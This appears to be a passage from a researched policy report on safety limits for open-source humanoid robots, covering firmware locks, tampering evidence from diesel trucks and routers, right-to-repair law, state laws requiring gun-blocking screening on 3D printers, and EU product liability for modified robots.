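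These numbers can't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many repairs independent companies carried out. The FDA could only estimate that there were between 16,520 and 20,830 of these companies. Its search of published research found 502 articles, of which one addressed the question, and that article didn't have enough detail to answer it. Manufacturers, who often compete with independents for repair work, had sent in 4,240 of the 4,301 reports. Of 40 complaints about inadequate servicing, 29 were about manufacturers and ten about independent companies, though a difference in the number of repairs might explain that.

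The FDA concluded that the evidence was too thin to show whether there was a widespread safety problem, and that many manufacturers and independents do good work. AdvaMed (2018), a trade association of device makers, replied that these statements appear to contradict each other, but both can be true, because many companies can do good work while the share doing bad work remains unknown.

For a robot builder, the bigger gap in this evidence is that it covers professional repairers. ECRI Institute, whose analysis the FDA used, searched 2.1 million reports and found only 86 problems related to servicing. But it excluded repairs and modifications by patients and other lay people, who are the closest match to somebody altering a robot at home. The FDA also says that most of the complaints and reports it received about bad servicing were actually about remanufacturing, which suggests that changing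 a machine causes more trouble than restoring it.

### Diesel trucks without their emission controls

Owners of diesel pickups have good reason to remove their engines' pollution controls, which include filters, catalysts and software. Owners who remove them save on maintenance and often gain power or fuel economy, while other people breathe the exhaust. US law prohibits the removal. In 2020, the civil penalty for each act of tampering was up to $4,819 for individuals and up to $48,192 for manufacturers and dealers.

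The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that people stripped all the emission controls from about 557,000 heavy pickups between 2009 and 2019. Rather than inspecting trucks, the agency used records from 26 companies to count sales of "delete tunes", software that lets an engine run normally without its emission controls. It assumed that each sale meant one stripped truck, because the sellers, whose business was defeating the truck makers' software, usually lock each copy of their own to a single vehicle's identification number.

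The EPA confirmed 352,109 trucks from the records. For some products, it had sales figures only from distributors and assumed that these covered 25%, 50% or 75% of the total, depending on how many other sellers it could find. At 50%, for example, it counted 1,000 recorded sales as 2,000 trucks. These estimates raised the total to 557,478, about 15% of the 3.8 million such trucks registered in 2016 that were new enough to have the controls. The confirmed count alone is about 9%.

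The EPA stresses that this is not a nationwide estimate of tampering. It had no sales data for 12 of the products it knew about, and it left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. On a podcast, EPA (2023) quoted one staff member's estimate that the rate could be as high as 40% if the count included other types of diesel truck and partial tampering, but added that "no one really knows".

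Closed software and heavy penalties therefore failed to prevent removal on a large scale. About half of the tampering happened by the time a truck was three years old, so most of these owners were not trying to keep a worn-out vehicle running. But the controls still did a lot of good. The EPA's figures imply that a stripped truck emits about 17 times as much nitrogen oxide over its life as an intact one, so an intact truck avoids about 94% of the pollution. Treating all owners as one group in the formula for remaining harm, with e = 0.94 and r = 0.15, gives

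R = 1 − 0.94 × (1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.20

The controls prevented roughly 80% of the pollution, although the stripped trucks produced about three quarters of what remained. Even if owners had fully stripped 40% of trucks, the controls would have prevented over half. It is unclear how much of this the lock achieved, since many owners would have left the controls alone anyway and the EPA's count doesn't compare trucks with strong and weak software protection.

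In January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all criminal cases over such devices, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. Civil penalties remain. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 after installing software to cheat emissions tests, according to the same article. A lock would not have prevented that, because it protects whatever the manufacturer installs.

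### A radio rule that nearly locked every router

Limits on a wireless router's transmission power protect bystanders, as a robot's force limit does. A router that transmits too strongly, or on the wrong frequency, can interfere with other people's communications. In March 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the US, published software security requirements meant to keep routers within their limits. The digital rights group EFF said the wording seemed to encourage manufacturers to block third-party firmware, particularly DD-WRT, a popular open-source replacement.

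A proposal made that July covered only software that controls the radio. But separating the radio settings from the rest of a router's software takes work, and a commentator quoted by prpl Foundation (2015), a non-profit that promotes open-source firmware, asked why a company in a hurry would not "just take the easiest method and lock everything down". TP-Link, a large router maker, began locking down its routers, while Linksys worked with open-source developers to keep its routers open.

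After thousands of people wrote in, the FCC said in November that it had never meant to ban open firmware, and it removed the wording that had caused the trouble, according to the repair company iFixit. By then, TP-Link was already preparing to lock its firmware.

TP-Link paid $200,000 in an August 2016 settlement with the FCC because a country setting in its own firmware, rather than any open firmware, had let users exceed US limits. According to CommLawBlog (2016), which is written by telecoms lawyers, TP-Link's repair had blocked all software changes, and the FCC thought this went too far. The settlement required TP-Link to cooperate with outside developers so that customers could install the developers' firmware. TP-Link then announced that developers would have to show that their firmware could not reach the frequency or power settings.

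EFF welcomed the result but saw a remaining problem. To comply with the FCC's rules, a manufacturer could either lock the small piece of firmware that runs the radio, so the owner never fully controls the router, or build a radio that can't exceed the limits. A robot maker can limit force in the same two ways, by locking the motor firmware or using a weaker motor.

The dispute is also a warning to lawmakers who want to stop a machine from doing one particular job, as some in New York and California want to stop 3D printers from making gun parts. Even a narrow rule can lead manufacturers to lock the firmware completely if that is the cheapest way to comply.

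### The law in late 2026

In the United States, copyright law backs up firmware locks. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it illegal, even for a device's owner, to bypass a lock that controls access to copyrighted work, including firmware. The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years. The 2018 exemptions covered the repair of vehicles, smartphones and home appliances. The 2021 exemptions added medical devices and most devices designed mainly for consumers. The 2024 exemptions renewed these, added commercial kitchen equipment such as ice-cream machines, and run until October 2027.

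For consumer devices, the rules define repair as restoring the device to its original specifications, including any authorised changes to them. The owner of a home robot can therefore probably get round a lock to fix a broken joint, but probably not to raise a torque cap. The exemptions also don't allow anyone to distribute tools for getting round locks, so owners who can't write their own will find it hard to use the exemptions.

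The case against the tractor maker Deere relied on competition law instead. The FTC and five states sued in January 2025, alleging that Deere kept the full version of its repair software for its authorised dealers. Deere denied any wrongdoing and settled on 8 July 2026. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that the settlement requires Deere to make its diagnostic and repair tools available to farmers and independent shops, pay the states $1 million for their costs, and accept ten years of oversight. The order still needed a judge's approval when the article appeared. Deere had already agreed in April to pay farmers $99 million in a separate class action.

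*Deere Settles Lawsuit by FTC, States Over Equipment Repair Restrictions* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the settlement requires Deere to share any new repair tool once more than half of its dealers have it. Enforceable terms matter here because Deere had promised farmers such tools before. 404 Media, a technology news site, reports that those tools were often missing, overpriced or worse than what dealers had.

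The settlement leaves Deere's locks in place but gives farmers the tools that dealers use to work with them. These tools can pair electronic components and restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown, which AgWeb's *FTC Orders John Deere Provide Repair Software and Diagnostic Tools to Farmers* calls a bypass. A farmer in the middle of a harvest has good reason to want this, but the same tool could let somebody keep restarting the machine without ever fixing the fault. A robot maker that gives owners a tool for clearing safety faults will face the same problem. It could limit the number of restarts, or let the robot run only at low torque until the fault is fixed.

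Some US states have banned pairing directly. Oregon's 2024 law was the first to stop manufacturers of consumer electronics from using pairing to disable a working replacement part, reduce a device's performance or display misleading warnings about the part. It applies to devices made from 2025 onwards. A similar ban in Colorado took effect in January 2026.

The EU's repair directive has applied since 31 July 2026. It requires manufacturers of listed products, including washing machines, refrigerators, phones and tablets, to offer repairs at a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee has expired. They may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have legitimate and objective reasons. The directive also protects independent repairers' use of 3D-printed spare parts that meet safety and intellectual property law. Humanoid robots are not on the list. If the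 EU added them, a manufacturer could probably defend a locked torque cap on safety grounds more easily than a lock that rejects a printed gear.

### Locking one part of an open robot

Locking all of a robot's software contradicts an open design, because the owner could read the code but not change what the robot does. Some open-source licences also rule it out. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a widely used one, requires a company that sells a consumer product containing the licensed software to supply any keys the buyer needs to run a modified version. This doesn't apply if nobody, including the company, can install new software on the device.

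A lock on a single component is more plausible, and the component's supplier may impose it rather than the robot's designers. Ficht and colleagues built their AGILOped humanoid from off-the-shelf actuators. If the supplier of such an actuator made it accept only firmware the supplier had signed, every robot that used the part would have a locked torque cap, however open the rest of the design was. Builders could still retrain the walking controller, as openpilot users can change the driving model without touching the board that enforces the steering limits.

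A determined owner of a Berkeley Humanoid Lite could get around locked driver boards by replacing them. Other boards can drive the same motors, and 22 of them at $19 each would cost about $418, a tenth of the robot's price. The manufacturer could try to prevent this by having the robot's main computer check for the original boards, but that computer runs open software, so the owner could delete the check. A careless owner might well leave the locked limits in place to avoid buying, fitting and configuring 22 boards.

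| Option | What it takes to exceed the limit | What the owner loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap in open firmware | Editing a file | Nothing |
| Signed firmware, owner holds a key | Editing a file and signing it | Nothing, if she keeps the key safe |
| Locked cap, open firmware around it | New driver boards | The ability to raise or correct the cap |
| All motor firmware locked | New driver boards | The ability to fix any fault in it |
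| Smaller motors | New motors, and often new gears and boards | Strength |

Locking all the motor firmware protects the cap no better than locking the cap alone, and it restricts the owner much more. Suppose the firmware has a watchdog timer that would make a two-legged robot fall. If the firmware were open, the owner could make the timer damp the motors instead, so that the robot sinks more slowly. If it were locked, she would have to wait for the manufacturer to make the change, and the manufacturer may have lost interest in the product or gone out of business. EFF made the same complaint about routers, whose makers often neglect the firmware after the sale while volunteers keep fixing security holes.

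Even if only the torque cap is locked, a cap based on a vendor's inaccurate figures, like those Kim and colleagues found, would allow the wrong torque until the manufacturer corrected it. If the owner can lower the cap but not raise it, she can at least correct an error that makes the robot too strong.

The formula for remaining harm gives a rough idea of whether a lock is worth these disadvantages. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, 20% of careless users removed the control and R was 0.38. If a lock cut that 20% to 5%, R would fall to about 0.30. But if owners could no longer fix faults in the control, it might prevent only 70% of the harm while in place instead of 80%, and R would be 0.39, slightly worse than with no lock. With these numbers, the lock is worthwhile only if the control still prevents at least 72% of the harm while in place.

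### Replacing closed parts to protect data

Locked or closed parts also make it hard to know what a robot does with the data it collects. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, an institute at the Czech Technical University, describes humanoids as networked mobile computers with sensors, which now routinely receive remote updates and send reports to the manufacturer's servers. A care home may reasonably want to know where the robot's camera images go.

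Biström, Kuvaja Adolfsson and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Sourcing a Humanoid Robot*, tried to answer such questions for a commercial service robot by making its key components open. They used basic data and network analysis tools to examine how its sensors and features worked, and ranked the data streams by sensitivity to decide what to change first. They could modify some features so that nothing interfered with the data, but other sensors and systems needed replacing. The work took extensive technical knowledge, and they had not yet confirmed that the result was suitable for sensitive settings.

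A care home is unlikely to have that knowledge, so before buying it should ask whether it, or a contractor it trusts, can replace the software on each part that records or transmits data. A locked torque cap need not prevent this if it is on the motor boards, which have no access to the camera. The manufacturer should also have an independent party hold the signing key and release it if the company stops supporting the robot, so that owners can still correct a cap that turns out to be wrong.

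## Screening what 3D printers make

A firmware lock works only on a machine sold with the lock installed, and a person who prints an open robot's body and loads the code herself never buys such a machine. A government that wanted to limit home-built robots might therefore regulate what she does buy, the printer and the parts. New York and California passed laws in 2026 meant to make 3D printers block the printing of guns, which, like open robots, can be made at home from published files. Neither law's sales rule is in force yet, so the evidence is mostly about how hard such a rule is to write and what it would probably do.

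### Serial numbers, kits and files

US federal law controls guns mainly at the point of sale. Licensed manufacturers put a serial number on each gun's frame or receiver, the part that the other parts attach to, and licensed dealers run a background check on the buyer. A gun without a serial number is called a ghost gun. For years people could buy one as a kit to finish at home, without a background check, because no single part counted as a gun.

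In April 2022 the federal firearms agency, the ATF, closed much of this gap by extending the definition of a firearm to unfinished frames and to kits that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the Court accepted that the word "weapon" can describe an unfinished object whose purpose is clear. But the rule mostly affects sellers. Federal law still allows people who may legally own a gun to make one themselves, according to *AB 2047* (2026), the California Senate Public Safety Committee's analysis of the state's printer bill.

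Some states go further. California has treated unfinished frames much like complete guns since 2022, and a 2023 law allows only licensed manufacturers to make guns with 3D printers. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* lists new state laws in 2026, including Maine's requirement for serial numbers on privately made guns and Colorado's ban on printing guns or unfinished gun parts.

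States have also tried to stop the spread of the design files. New Jersey prohibits unlicensed people from possessing them, and California allows lawsuits against people who distribute them. These laws raise an old question about whether computer code is protected speech. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026) traces the dispute through several federal appeals courts. One held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Another asked in 2001 whether the code conveyed information to a person or only instructed a computer. In February 2026 a third ruled against Defense Distributed, a company that publishes gun designs, in its challenge to New Jersey's ban on distributing them. The court held that code is protected only if the person sharing it can show an expressive purpose.

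That ruling makes laws on files easier to defend in court but not much easier to enforce, because people can email a file or keep it on a memory stick long before anyone prints a gun from it. Legislators turned to the printer because a printed gun has to be made on one.

### What the recovery figures show

For 2017, police reported recovering about 1,600 privately made guns, or ghost guns, in crimes. For 2023, they reported nearly 27,500, according to federal figures cited in *First-of-its-kind law in New York* (Lieb, 2026). The federal report did not specify how many came from 3D printers, so the figures can't show how much of the problem a printer law would address.

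California's figures rose even faster and then fell. Police there recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, when they made up 18.5% of all the crime guns reported. By 2023 the number had fallen by 23%. The federal kit rule and California's own law, both from 2022, may not explain all of the fall, because the Public Safety Committee puts the peak in late 2021 or early 2022, before the federal rule. Gun violence had surged across the country in those years, and some of the fall may be due to the end of that surge. The rules may still have had effects that these figures don't yet include, since a kit bought in 2020 could turn up at a crime scene in 2023.

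All these figures count guns that police found and reported, not guns that people made. Part of the rise may be due to officers learning to recognise and report them.

The usual figure for printed guns is a rise in recoveries of about 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. It comes from Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the California bill. The Judiciary Committee, citing a news report on the group's data, says the figure covers major cities. Neither committee gives the starting number, so an elevenfold rise could still be a small number of guns. Printed guns may have increased while the total fell, partly because kits became harder to buy. If so, the kit rule moved some makers to printers. New York's new law requires police to report recoveries of printed guns to the state, which should eventually provide a better count.

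### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines blocking technology as hardware, software or firmware that lets a printer start a job only after an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law's definition of a 3D printer also covers machines that cut an object from a block of material, such as computer-controlled mills.

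The law leaves the technical questions to a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, artificial intelligence and gun regulation. The state has 90 days to convene the group, which then has a year to recommend minimum standards. The state must issue rules within nine months of receiving them, and the ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. These periods add up to three years, so the ban would start around the middle of 2029. If the group concludes that the technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules until the group changes its mind.

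The state may also build a library of gun design files, including scans of seized guns, for companies that develop the screening. The library would need careful protection because it would contain the files that the state wants to keep out of circulation.

According to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), the $5,000 penalty applies only to a "gun industry member", a term defined elsewhere in state law. News reports describe the penalty more broadly, as $5,000 for each printer sold in breach of the law. Against other sellers, the attorney general can seek a court order and make them give up the money they received, and anyone harmed by a violation can sue. A licensed gunsmith may buy a printer without the technology, but only after writing to the attorney general for permission.

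### California's bill, version by version

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2047 in California in February 2026. Legislators weakened the bill at almost every stage; CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the successive versions.

| Version | What the screening had to withstand | Start of the sales ban | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | A "technically skilled user" | 1 March 2029 | Lawsuits and a new crime |
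| June | "Foreseeable circumvention attempts" | 1 December 2029 | Lawsuits and a new crime |
| Signed in September | Whatever the state decides after a standard exists | One year after the state issues rules | None stated |

The first version of the bill would have had the state certify each screening algorithm and required the rest of the system to "effectively prevent a technically skilled user" from evading it. The June version required only that the system "substantially reduce the likelihood" of foreseeable attempts. EFF, which opposed the bill throughout, read this as an admission that the technology doesn't work. A kinder reading is that no safety control stops every skilled person, and a law that demands it will either fail or lead manufacturers to lock everything. But under the June version, a printer could pass even if an experienced hobbyist could get around the screening in an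 evening, provided that nobody had foreseen the method.

The June version described two ways to build in the screening. The printer's firmware could check every job, or the printer could accept jobs only from approved software. Either would amount to a firmware lock on the part of the machine that starts a job. A third option allowed designs compatible with open-source tools, but only if they screened every job as reliably as the other two and were as hard for a "technically skilled user" to defeat. The June version dropped that tougher phrase from the general standard but kept it in the condition for open-source designs. That condition would be very hard to meet with software that anyone may edit.

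The biggest change came in August. Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) reports that the Senate deleted the detailed requirements for the algorithm, the list of approved printers and a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation. The state would now wait for ASTM International, a private body that writes industrial standards, to publish a standard for blocking technology. Fabbaloo, a 3D printing news site that considers the whole idea unworkable, suspects that senators wanted to vote for a gun law while leaving someone else to stop it. That is speculation, though it would explain why the bill passed so easily. The Assembly approved the final version 60 to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September.

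Under the final text, California's Department of Justice must check every three months, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is technologically feasible, the department has two years to write rules, and the sales ban begins a year after they appear. The Public Safety Committee had heard that ASTM would publish a few months before September 2028, so the ban could start around the middle of 2031. If there is no standard by 1 July 2029, the department may stop checking, in which case the law would remain but the ban would never start.

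The final text is stricter than the June version in one respect, because it drops most of the exemptions. The June version exempted printers sold only to licensed gun makers, law enforcement or certain engineering companies, as well as older printers that owners resold privately. The signed law exempts only printers used exclusively to make props for the entertainment industry, though the department may add exceptions. Everytown says in *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D-Printed Guns* (2026) that the law focuses on future sales of consumer printers, but the text has no such limit, so selling an old printer to a neighbour would be illegal once the ban starts.

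The law makes the sale "unlawful" but sets no fine, creates no right to sue and does not make it a crime to disable the screening. Other state laws might provide for these. GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), a bill-tracking page, still summarises the law as requiring certified algorithms and creating a circumvention crime, although the official text on the same page contains neither.

### How often a screen would be wrong

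Software called a slicer cuts a three-dimensional model into thin layers and turns them into movement instructions, which the printer's firmware follows. A screening program can check the model or the instructions by comparing the shape with a library of gun parts. An engineering professor quoted by Lieb likens this to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photo. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that sells shape-matching technology, told Lieb that geometric search is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". However, the Public Safety Committee's staff could not find any performance standard for software that detects gun designs.

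Even a good program would make a lot of mistakes, because gun parts are rare among the things people print. Suppose that one print job in 100,000 is a gun part, that the program catches 90% of them, and that it wrongly stops 0.1% of all other jobs. These numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones. In 10 million jobs, the results would be:

| | Gun parts | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
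| Stopped | 90 | about 10,000 |
| Printed | 10 | about 9,990,000 |

The program would wrongly block about 110 jobs for each gun part it caught. Even if it caught every gun part, it would still wrongly block 100 jobs for each one. Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more. At a rate of 0.01%, the program would wrongly block about 11 jobs for each gun part it caught, and at one in 111,000 it would make as many wrong blocks as correct ones.

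If a is the share of jobs that are gun parts, s the share of those that the program catches, and f the share of other jobs that it wrongly stops, then

wrong blocks per correct block = f × (1 − a) / (s × a)

The ratio of wrong to correct blocks depends heavily on the share of print jobs that are gun parts. If only one job in a million were a gun part, the same program would make about 1,100 wrong blocks for each correct one.

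A blocked job would therefore be very weak evidence against the person who sent it. In the first example, fewer than one blocked job in 100 is a gun part, so if a printer company reported every block to the police, almost everyone it reported would be innocent.

The errors would also affect some users more than others. A program that mistakes a certain bracket for a gun part will probably do so every time, so a workshop that makes the bracket couldn't print it, while most users would never notice the screening. Fabbaloo points out that a gun barrel and an ordinary tube have much the same shape, and that a program cannot tell what somebody intends to do with a part. People who print round housings, tubes and levers would probably have the most trouble, and robot builders print many of these. If a builder prints 200 parts for a robot and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, she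 has about an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. Her chance would be higher if her parts look more like gun parts than the average print does.

### Who would be stopped

Supporters of the laws don't need the screening to stop everyone. Everytown argues that printers give guns to people who could not legally buy one, and its California examples include an 18-year-old in San Jose who had 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in his bedroom. The California Police Chiefs Association told the Public Safety Committee that preventing a gun from being made is better than prosecuting someone after it is used. Farrar adds that laws often change behaviour by removing the easy option, and that a blocked print may be enough to discourage most people who would otherwise try.

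This argument is sensible, but it fits some cases better than others. A curious teenager who downloads a file one evening might well give up when the printer blocks the print. The San Jose teenager had two printers and had already made dozens of guns, so he had presumably solved harder problems than a blocked print. Everybody who prints an illegal gun does so deliberately, so the useful distinction is how much effort they will put into getting round the screening.

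Bill Decker, who chairs the industry's Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that the association supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the Public Safety Committee much the same and added that people can build a printer from common components. Both states' laws regulate sales, so neither covers a printer that its owner built.

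By a rough estimate, the benefits would arrive slowly. If half of the people who would print a gun give up after a refusal, and the program catches 90% of their attempts, the screening would prevent 45% of the guns made on printers that have it. But the laws cover only sales after the ban begins, and Decker estimates that more than 3 million 3D printers already exist worldwide. If a tenth of printers are replaced each year, 30% would have the screening after three years, and it would prevent about 14% of printed guns in the third year. That share would keep rising as old printers wear out, unless somebody published an easy way around the screening, as happened with copy protection.

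The coalition also argues that printers lack the computing power to run the check, so companies would have to send every design to their own servers. That could expose a medical device, an unreleased product or a piece of protest equipment to the printer's manufacturer. Rory Mir of EFF warns that more aggressive screening blocks more innocent objects. The electronics company Adafruit warns in 3D Printing Industry's *California bill targeting 3D printed firearms passes Assembly* that rules tied to proprietary software or cloud checks could harm schools, small manufacturers and open-source firmware projects.

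The privacy objection is stronger than the objection that screening can't be perfect. A library small enough to store on the printer would avoid the privacy problem but would probably miss more designs. The New York working group could reduce the harm to privacy by requiring the check to run on the owner's computer and forbidding manufacturers to keep the files.

Courts could still strike down these laws. Gun owners' groups argue that the laws violate the Second Amendment. The Judiciary Committee thinks California's bill is fairly safe from that challenge because it regulates the sale of machines rather than guns. The committee is less sure about the First Amendment, since courts disagree about when code counts as speech.

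### Robot parts as points of control

Gun laws can target the frame, because every gun has one and it has no use except in a gun. A robot like Berkeley Humanoid Lite has no such part. Screening robot parts would also have no ban to enforce. California already prohibits unlicensed people from printing a gun, but printing a robot leg is legal, however strong the leg is.

Screening software could learn to recognise a cycloidal gearbox, but the same gearbox could turn a telescope mount, a garage door or a wheelchair. Suppose one such gearbox in 10,000 is for a robot that somebody will use to hurt people. A program that recognised every gearbox without error would stop 9,999 harmless ones for each harmful one. Better software would not help, because harmful and harmless gearboxes can have the same shape.

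Builders can't print motors, but controlling motor sales would also affect people who buy them for other uses. The Berkeley robot's 22 motors are made for drones, and a quadcopter uses four, so to a shop the order would look like enough for five drones, with two spares. If the shop required a licence, nearly all the applicants would be drone hobbyists.

A rule could instead cover only powerful motors, but that would limit only some of the harm a robot can do. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by turning speed:

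P = τ × ω

Here τ is the torque and ω the joint's speed in radians per second. A joint that pushes with 20 Nm while turning at 5 radians per second delivers 100 watts. If it pushes equally hard at 0.1 radians per second, it delivers only 2 watts, which a very small motor can manage with enough gearing. A limit on motor power could therefore prevent fast, heavy blows but would do little to stop a limb from slowly crushing a hand.

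Batteries are no easier to restrict. A robot builder has to buy the cells, but so does everyone who makes a battery for an e-bike or a power tool. A sales limit on high-voltage packs would not stop a builder from connecting two ordinary packs in series, as AGILOped's designers did.

| Part | Can a builder make it at home? | Other common uses | What a limit on sales could reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
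| Motor | No, in practice | Drones | Fast, heavy blows |
| Gearbox | Yes, on a printer | Any machine that needs slow, strong motion | Very little |
| Battery | Only from bought cells | E-bikes, power tools | Top speed and running time |
| Driver board | Possibly, but it is cheaper to buy one | Any small electric motor | Torque, until she fits another board |

These judgements are based on how the parts work, because none of the gun laws covers them. They might be different for a very large buyer, since an order for thousands of matched, high-torque actuators is unusual enough for a supplier to ask questions, while an order for 22 is not.

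The most useful part of an armed robot to control is the weapon. The developer who put a rifle on a voice-controlled mount in 2025 also needed motors, a frame and a language model, all of which have many harmless uses. The rifle was the part that US law already regulated, and dealers have to check a buyer's background before selling one, so screening motors as well would add very little.

Suppliers can still make robots safer without turning anyone away. A company that sells driver boards or complete actuators could ship them with a low torque cap and explain on the first page of the manual how to raise it. A determined builder would raise it within minutes, but a beginner who forgot to set a cap would still get a robot with limited torque, and a school that bought a kit would not depend on whoever assembled it to set one. The printers sold without heating protection show how much a seller's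 default matters.

The printer laws could affect open-robot builders sooner than any rule on robot parts. Many of these builders use printers with open firmware, and Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) predicts that open-source printer designs won't include the screening and may disappear from the state's shops. A builder in New York could keep her old printer or build one, but a school that wanted to print its own robot would have to buy a printer that screens every part. If the working group tests its standards on ordinary mechanical parts as well as gun files, it will find out in advance how often the screening interferes with printing them.

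## Assigning responsibility for a modified robot

Liability law determines who pays after a robot has hurt somebody, whereas printer screening would act, if it worked at all, before the robot was built. Responsibility is harder than usual to assign for an open robot because several people who have never met may each have contributed to it.

Suppose a volunteer publishes free drawings and firmware for a small humanoid, with the torque of each joint capped at 6 Nm. A shop sells the parts as a kit under its own name but leaves out the elbow cover. The owner raises the cap to 20 Nm so that the robot can lift her shopping. A visitor rests his hand on the arm, and the elbow traps his finger 10 cm from the joint's axis. The joint presses with 200 N, well above the 140 N limit for a pinned hand, and injures the finger. With the original cap, it would have pressed with 60 N.

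In the EU, the answer depends partly on when the shop sold the kit, because three laws are changing at about the same time.

| Law | Date | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | Duty to report security problems began |
| Product Liability Directive | 9 December 2026 | New rules cover products first sold from this date |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |

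The EU corrected the liability directive's cut-off in May 2026, so it covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The date for machinery has not moved, according to EUROGIP's August update, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Machinery sold before 20 January 2027 must comply with the 2006 directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). A kit sold on 24 December 2026 would therefore fall under the new liability rules and the old machinery rules.

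### Substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation lists the safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine. A later change, physical or digital, counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either a guard or protective device that involves altering the machine's safety control system, or extra protection to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

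Doubling the length of the robot's legs would probably be a substantial change, because a taller robot needs new measures to stay upright. Raising the torque cap is a less clear case. It increases a risk, but it is a substantial change only if the robot then needs something like a pressure-sensitive skin wired into its stop function, rather than just a plain plastic cover over the elbow.

A shop that ships a robot with a low torque cap and explains in the manual how to raise it has foreseen the change, so it would probably have to cover the higher setting in its risk assessment. Shops should still include these instructions because they help careful owners. The manual could give a tested maximum, such as 10 Nm, and a setting above that would more plausibly count as a change by the owner that the shop had not planned for.

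A person who makes a substantial modification normally takes on the manufacturer's duties, and has to assess the machine and declare, on her sole responsibility, that it meets the requirements. But Article 18 exempts a non-professional user who changes her own machine for her own use, so the owner in the example is not a manufacturer, however high she sets the cap. A teacher who made a substantial change for a class would not have this exemption.

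The regulation's definition of a manufacturer includes a person who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use, which covers someone who builds the robot from files. Read literally, the regulation gives a full set of duties to someone who prints a safe robot at home, but none to someone who buys a kit and makes it dangerous. Some builders may fall outside the regulation, because it excludes machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories and defines machinery as parts joined "for a specific application", which a robot with no fixed job may not have.

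The shop is a manufacturer because it markets the kit under its own name. If it adds a learned system that detects people and stops the robot, it may also need an outside body to assess that system. The regulation requires outside assessment for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but not for fixed programs such as a torque cap. EUROGIP reports that the EU must move its requirements for high-risk AI in machines into the regulation by 2 August 2028.

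### Who pays the visitor in the EU

The visitor would turn to the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), for compensation, because the Machinery Regulation does not provide any. He has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

He can't use the directive against the volunteer, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the Council's text of the same law, classes software as a product but its source code alone as information. It also classes a design file that drives a 3D printer as a product, but the file's author is liable only if the supply is commercial. A volunteer would lose the exemption by charging for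 the software, or by collecting users' personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility.

The shop can't shift liability to the volunteer, because a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. A "no warranty" notice doesn't help either, because under the directive, a contract can't limit what an injured person can claim.

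The owner is also outside the directive, which treats someone who substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer only if they then supply it or put it into service commercially. The visitor could sue her under national law, but in many cases would have to prove that she was careless. French law is an exception because it makes the person in charge of an object liable for the harm it causes, without proof of fault.

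The shop could argue that the defect arose after the sale, when the owner raised the cap, but the elbow already had no cover when the shop sold the kit. If a court finds that the missing cover was a defect and that it caused the injury together with the higher cap, the owner's change does not reduce the shop's liability to the visitor. On a claim of €10,000, the shop would owe the full amount and would then have to try to recover a share from the owner. If the owner had trapped her own finger instead, the court could reduce her award.

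An open design does not by itself make the shop responsible for every change. According to the preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or not prohibiting it. But a shop that can still send firmware updates keeps the product within its control and can be liable for failing to provide a safety update.

The directive also makes technical cases easier to prove. A court can order the shop to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, and the shop then has to rebut the presumption.

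### Security duties for open projects

The Cyber Resilience Act deals with a different danger, that somebody breaks into the robot's software. Its reporting duties are in force, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Under the deadlines listed in The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a manufacturer that learns of a flaw attackers are already using must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

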